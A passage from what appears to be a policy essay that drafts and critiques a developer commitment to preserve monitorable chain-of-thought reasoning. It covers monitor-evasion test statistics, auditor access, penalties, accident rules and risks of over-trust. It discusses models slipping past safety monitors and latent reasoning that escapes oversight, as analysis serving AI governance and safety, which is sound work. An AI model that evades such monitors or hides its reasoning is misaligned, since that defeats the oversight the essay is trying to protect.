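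This is close to Hubinger's rule, and the tests of Astra support it. If a model never gets past the monitors in 300 attempts, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With 30 attempts, it could say with the same confidence only that the rate is below 10%. A company could easily cheat by retesting until the model passes. A model that gets past the monitors 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing one round of 300 attempts, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one round in ten.

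The clause specifies the company's normal monitors because one built for the test could hide gaps in everyday coverage. Davies and Bearman note that exercises in which outsiders probed companies' defences have found such gaps. The biggest doubt is whether a company would obey the clause if its best model failed. Four leading developers retreated from their pledges to pause, and obeying the clause after a failed test would require much the same sacrifice.

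> 4. Reports. We publish a report on each model before we first use it, and every 31 March and 30 September. Each report states the model's depth, how readable and faithful its reasoning is, and how often our monitors catch misbehaviour with and without that reasoning. When we adopt a new test, we keep running the old one for two years.

Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each new model, and Redwood Research suggests about every six months. Six months is about the longest safe interval, because the impatient company in the earlier calculation kept its promise only if its rival noticed a breach within two quarters. Keeping the old tests prevents a company from hiding a decline by changing the measure. However, rivals also learn from a published decline that a company has found it worthwhile to give up some monitorability, which may encourage them to do the same.

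> 5. The auditor. An outside body chooses our auditor and pays it from a common fund. The auditor can read raw chains of thought, reward code and training records, question any employee, and, on a day of its choice, test the models we are using. It can publish its conclusions without our approval. A second auditor repeats a fifth of its tests.

Most of this comes from the Gujarat experiment, where a similar system made auditors more honest. Developers have already granted some of the access. Davies and Bearman describe a pilot assessment in which several developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought.

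Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. An auditor who only checked test scores might therefore certify something meaningless. That is a reason to let the auditor see the underlying evidence and to publish as much of it as possible, so that other researchers can develop better measures.

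> 6. Penalties. A late report or a refusal to admit the auditor is a breach, however well our models behave. The auditor announces any breach within a week. If we have not fixed it within 30 days, we pay $5 million a day into a fund for safety research. After 90 days we stop using the model concerned. If we concealed the breach, we pay $2 billion. An outside organisation named in this agreement can take us to binding arbitration.

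This clause is based partly on the rules of the chemical distributors, who expelled members for refusing inspections, and partly on the Bangladesh Accord, which let unions bring claims. Sixty days of payments would come to $300 million, as much as the cheating company in the invented example gained in a quarter. The $2 billion is about enough to deter a breach that stays hidden for eight quarters.

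A company has little obvious reason to volunteer for such penalties when the White House accord has none, but it might accept them if a large customer, an insurer or a government demanded it. The standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed could administer the penalties if its members couldn't vote to excuse each other.

> 7. Accidents. If we break the training rule by mistake and tell the auditor within 14 days of finding out, we pay nothing. We check every affected model and publish an account within 60 days. A second mistake of the same kind within two years counts as a breach. We keep our training and monitoring records for five years.

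Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted accidentally grading reasoning, and a heavy fine would have given them a reason to keep quiet. Forgiveness also makes the agreement less likely to collapse over an honest mistake. The records matter because oversight includes understanding an incident after it happens, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The clause forgives a mistake only once because a company could otherwise describe deliberate grading as an accident, or stop looking hard for errors because it faces no penalty for them.

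> 8. New developers. Any developer can join on the same terms and use the tests for free, but it can advertise its membership only after its first inspection. If a developer outside the agreement gains a large advantage from a design we have ruled out, we can ask the auditor to raise our depth limit, with 90 days' public notice. Our monitoring, reporting and audit duties do not change.

The wait for an inspection is meant to prevent the adverse selection that Responsible Care suffered. The clause that lets the limit rise at least makes the condition for raising it public and puts someone other than the company in charge of applying it. The clause could still look like an invitation to break the promise, because some competitor will nearly always have an advantage a company can point to. It also can't make an unwilling developer join.

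> 9. Revision. We can stop relying on the chain of thought once another method has caught at least as much misbehaviour in two successive models, on tests its designers had not seen. Until then we use both. We publish any other change to this commitment, with our reasons, 90 days before it takes effect.

This clause adds the test missing from the Frontier Model Forum's exception for better methods. The notice period should make it harder to weaken the commitment quietly, which Stelling and colleagues found had happened with some safety frameworks. Balesni's point about unknown dangers applies here too, because a new method could match the chain of thought on every test and still be much worse at revealing something nobody expected.

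### How the promise could backfire

Even a well-written promise could make people trust AI models too much. Responsible Care seems to have calmed investors without reducing its members' pollution, and an auditor's approval could do the same for AI. If monitoring halves the chance that an agent does undetected harm in each task, but a reassured bank gives agents three times as many tasks, the bank should expect 50% more undetected harm. Developers' staff could make the same mistake if they relied on the chain of thought and neglected their other defences. An auditor can reduce this danger by listing what its tests don't cover, though few customers will read the list.

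The promise could also hold back the developers most willing to make it. If latent reasoning turns out to be much cheaper to run, developers that refuse to use it may lose customers, researchers and influence to less careful companies, which would then build the most capable models. This objection is strongest against the limit on depth, which could make a developer's models much less efficient, and much weaker against publishing test results. It also leaves out the benefits a developer gets from legible reasoning, such as finding faults in its own training.

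A promise that lasts only a few years is also dangerous because companies keep buying chips and learning how to train larger models while it holds. If it then collapses, they could all apply that computing power to latent reasoning at once, and models' abilities could jump before anyone had learned to monitor the new designs. Without the promise, the change might have come gradually, with smaller models to learn from.

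A partial remedy, which Delaney and colleagues recommend, is for outside researchers to start now to develop ways to monitor and control the next generation of designs, in case efforts to preserve existing designs fail. These researchers will need models to practise on, and the exception for isolated test models would let developers build some.
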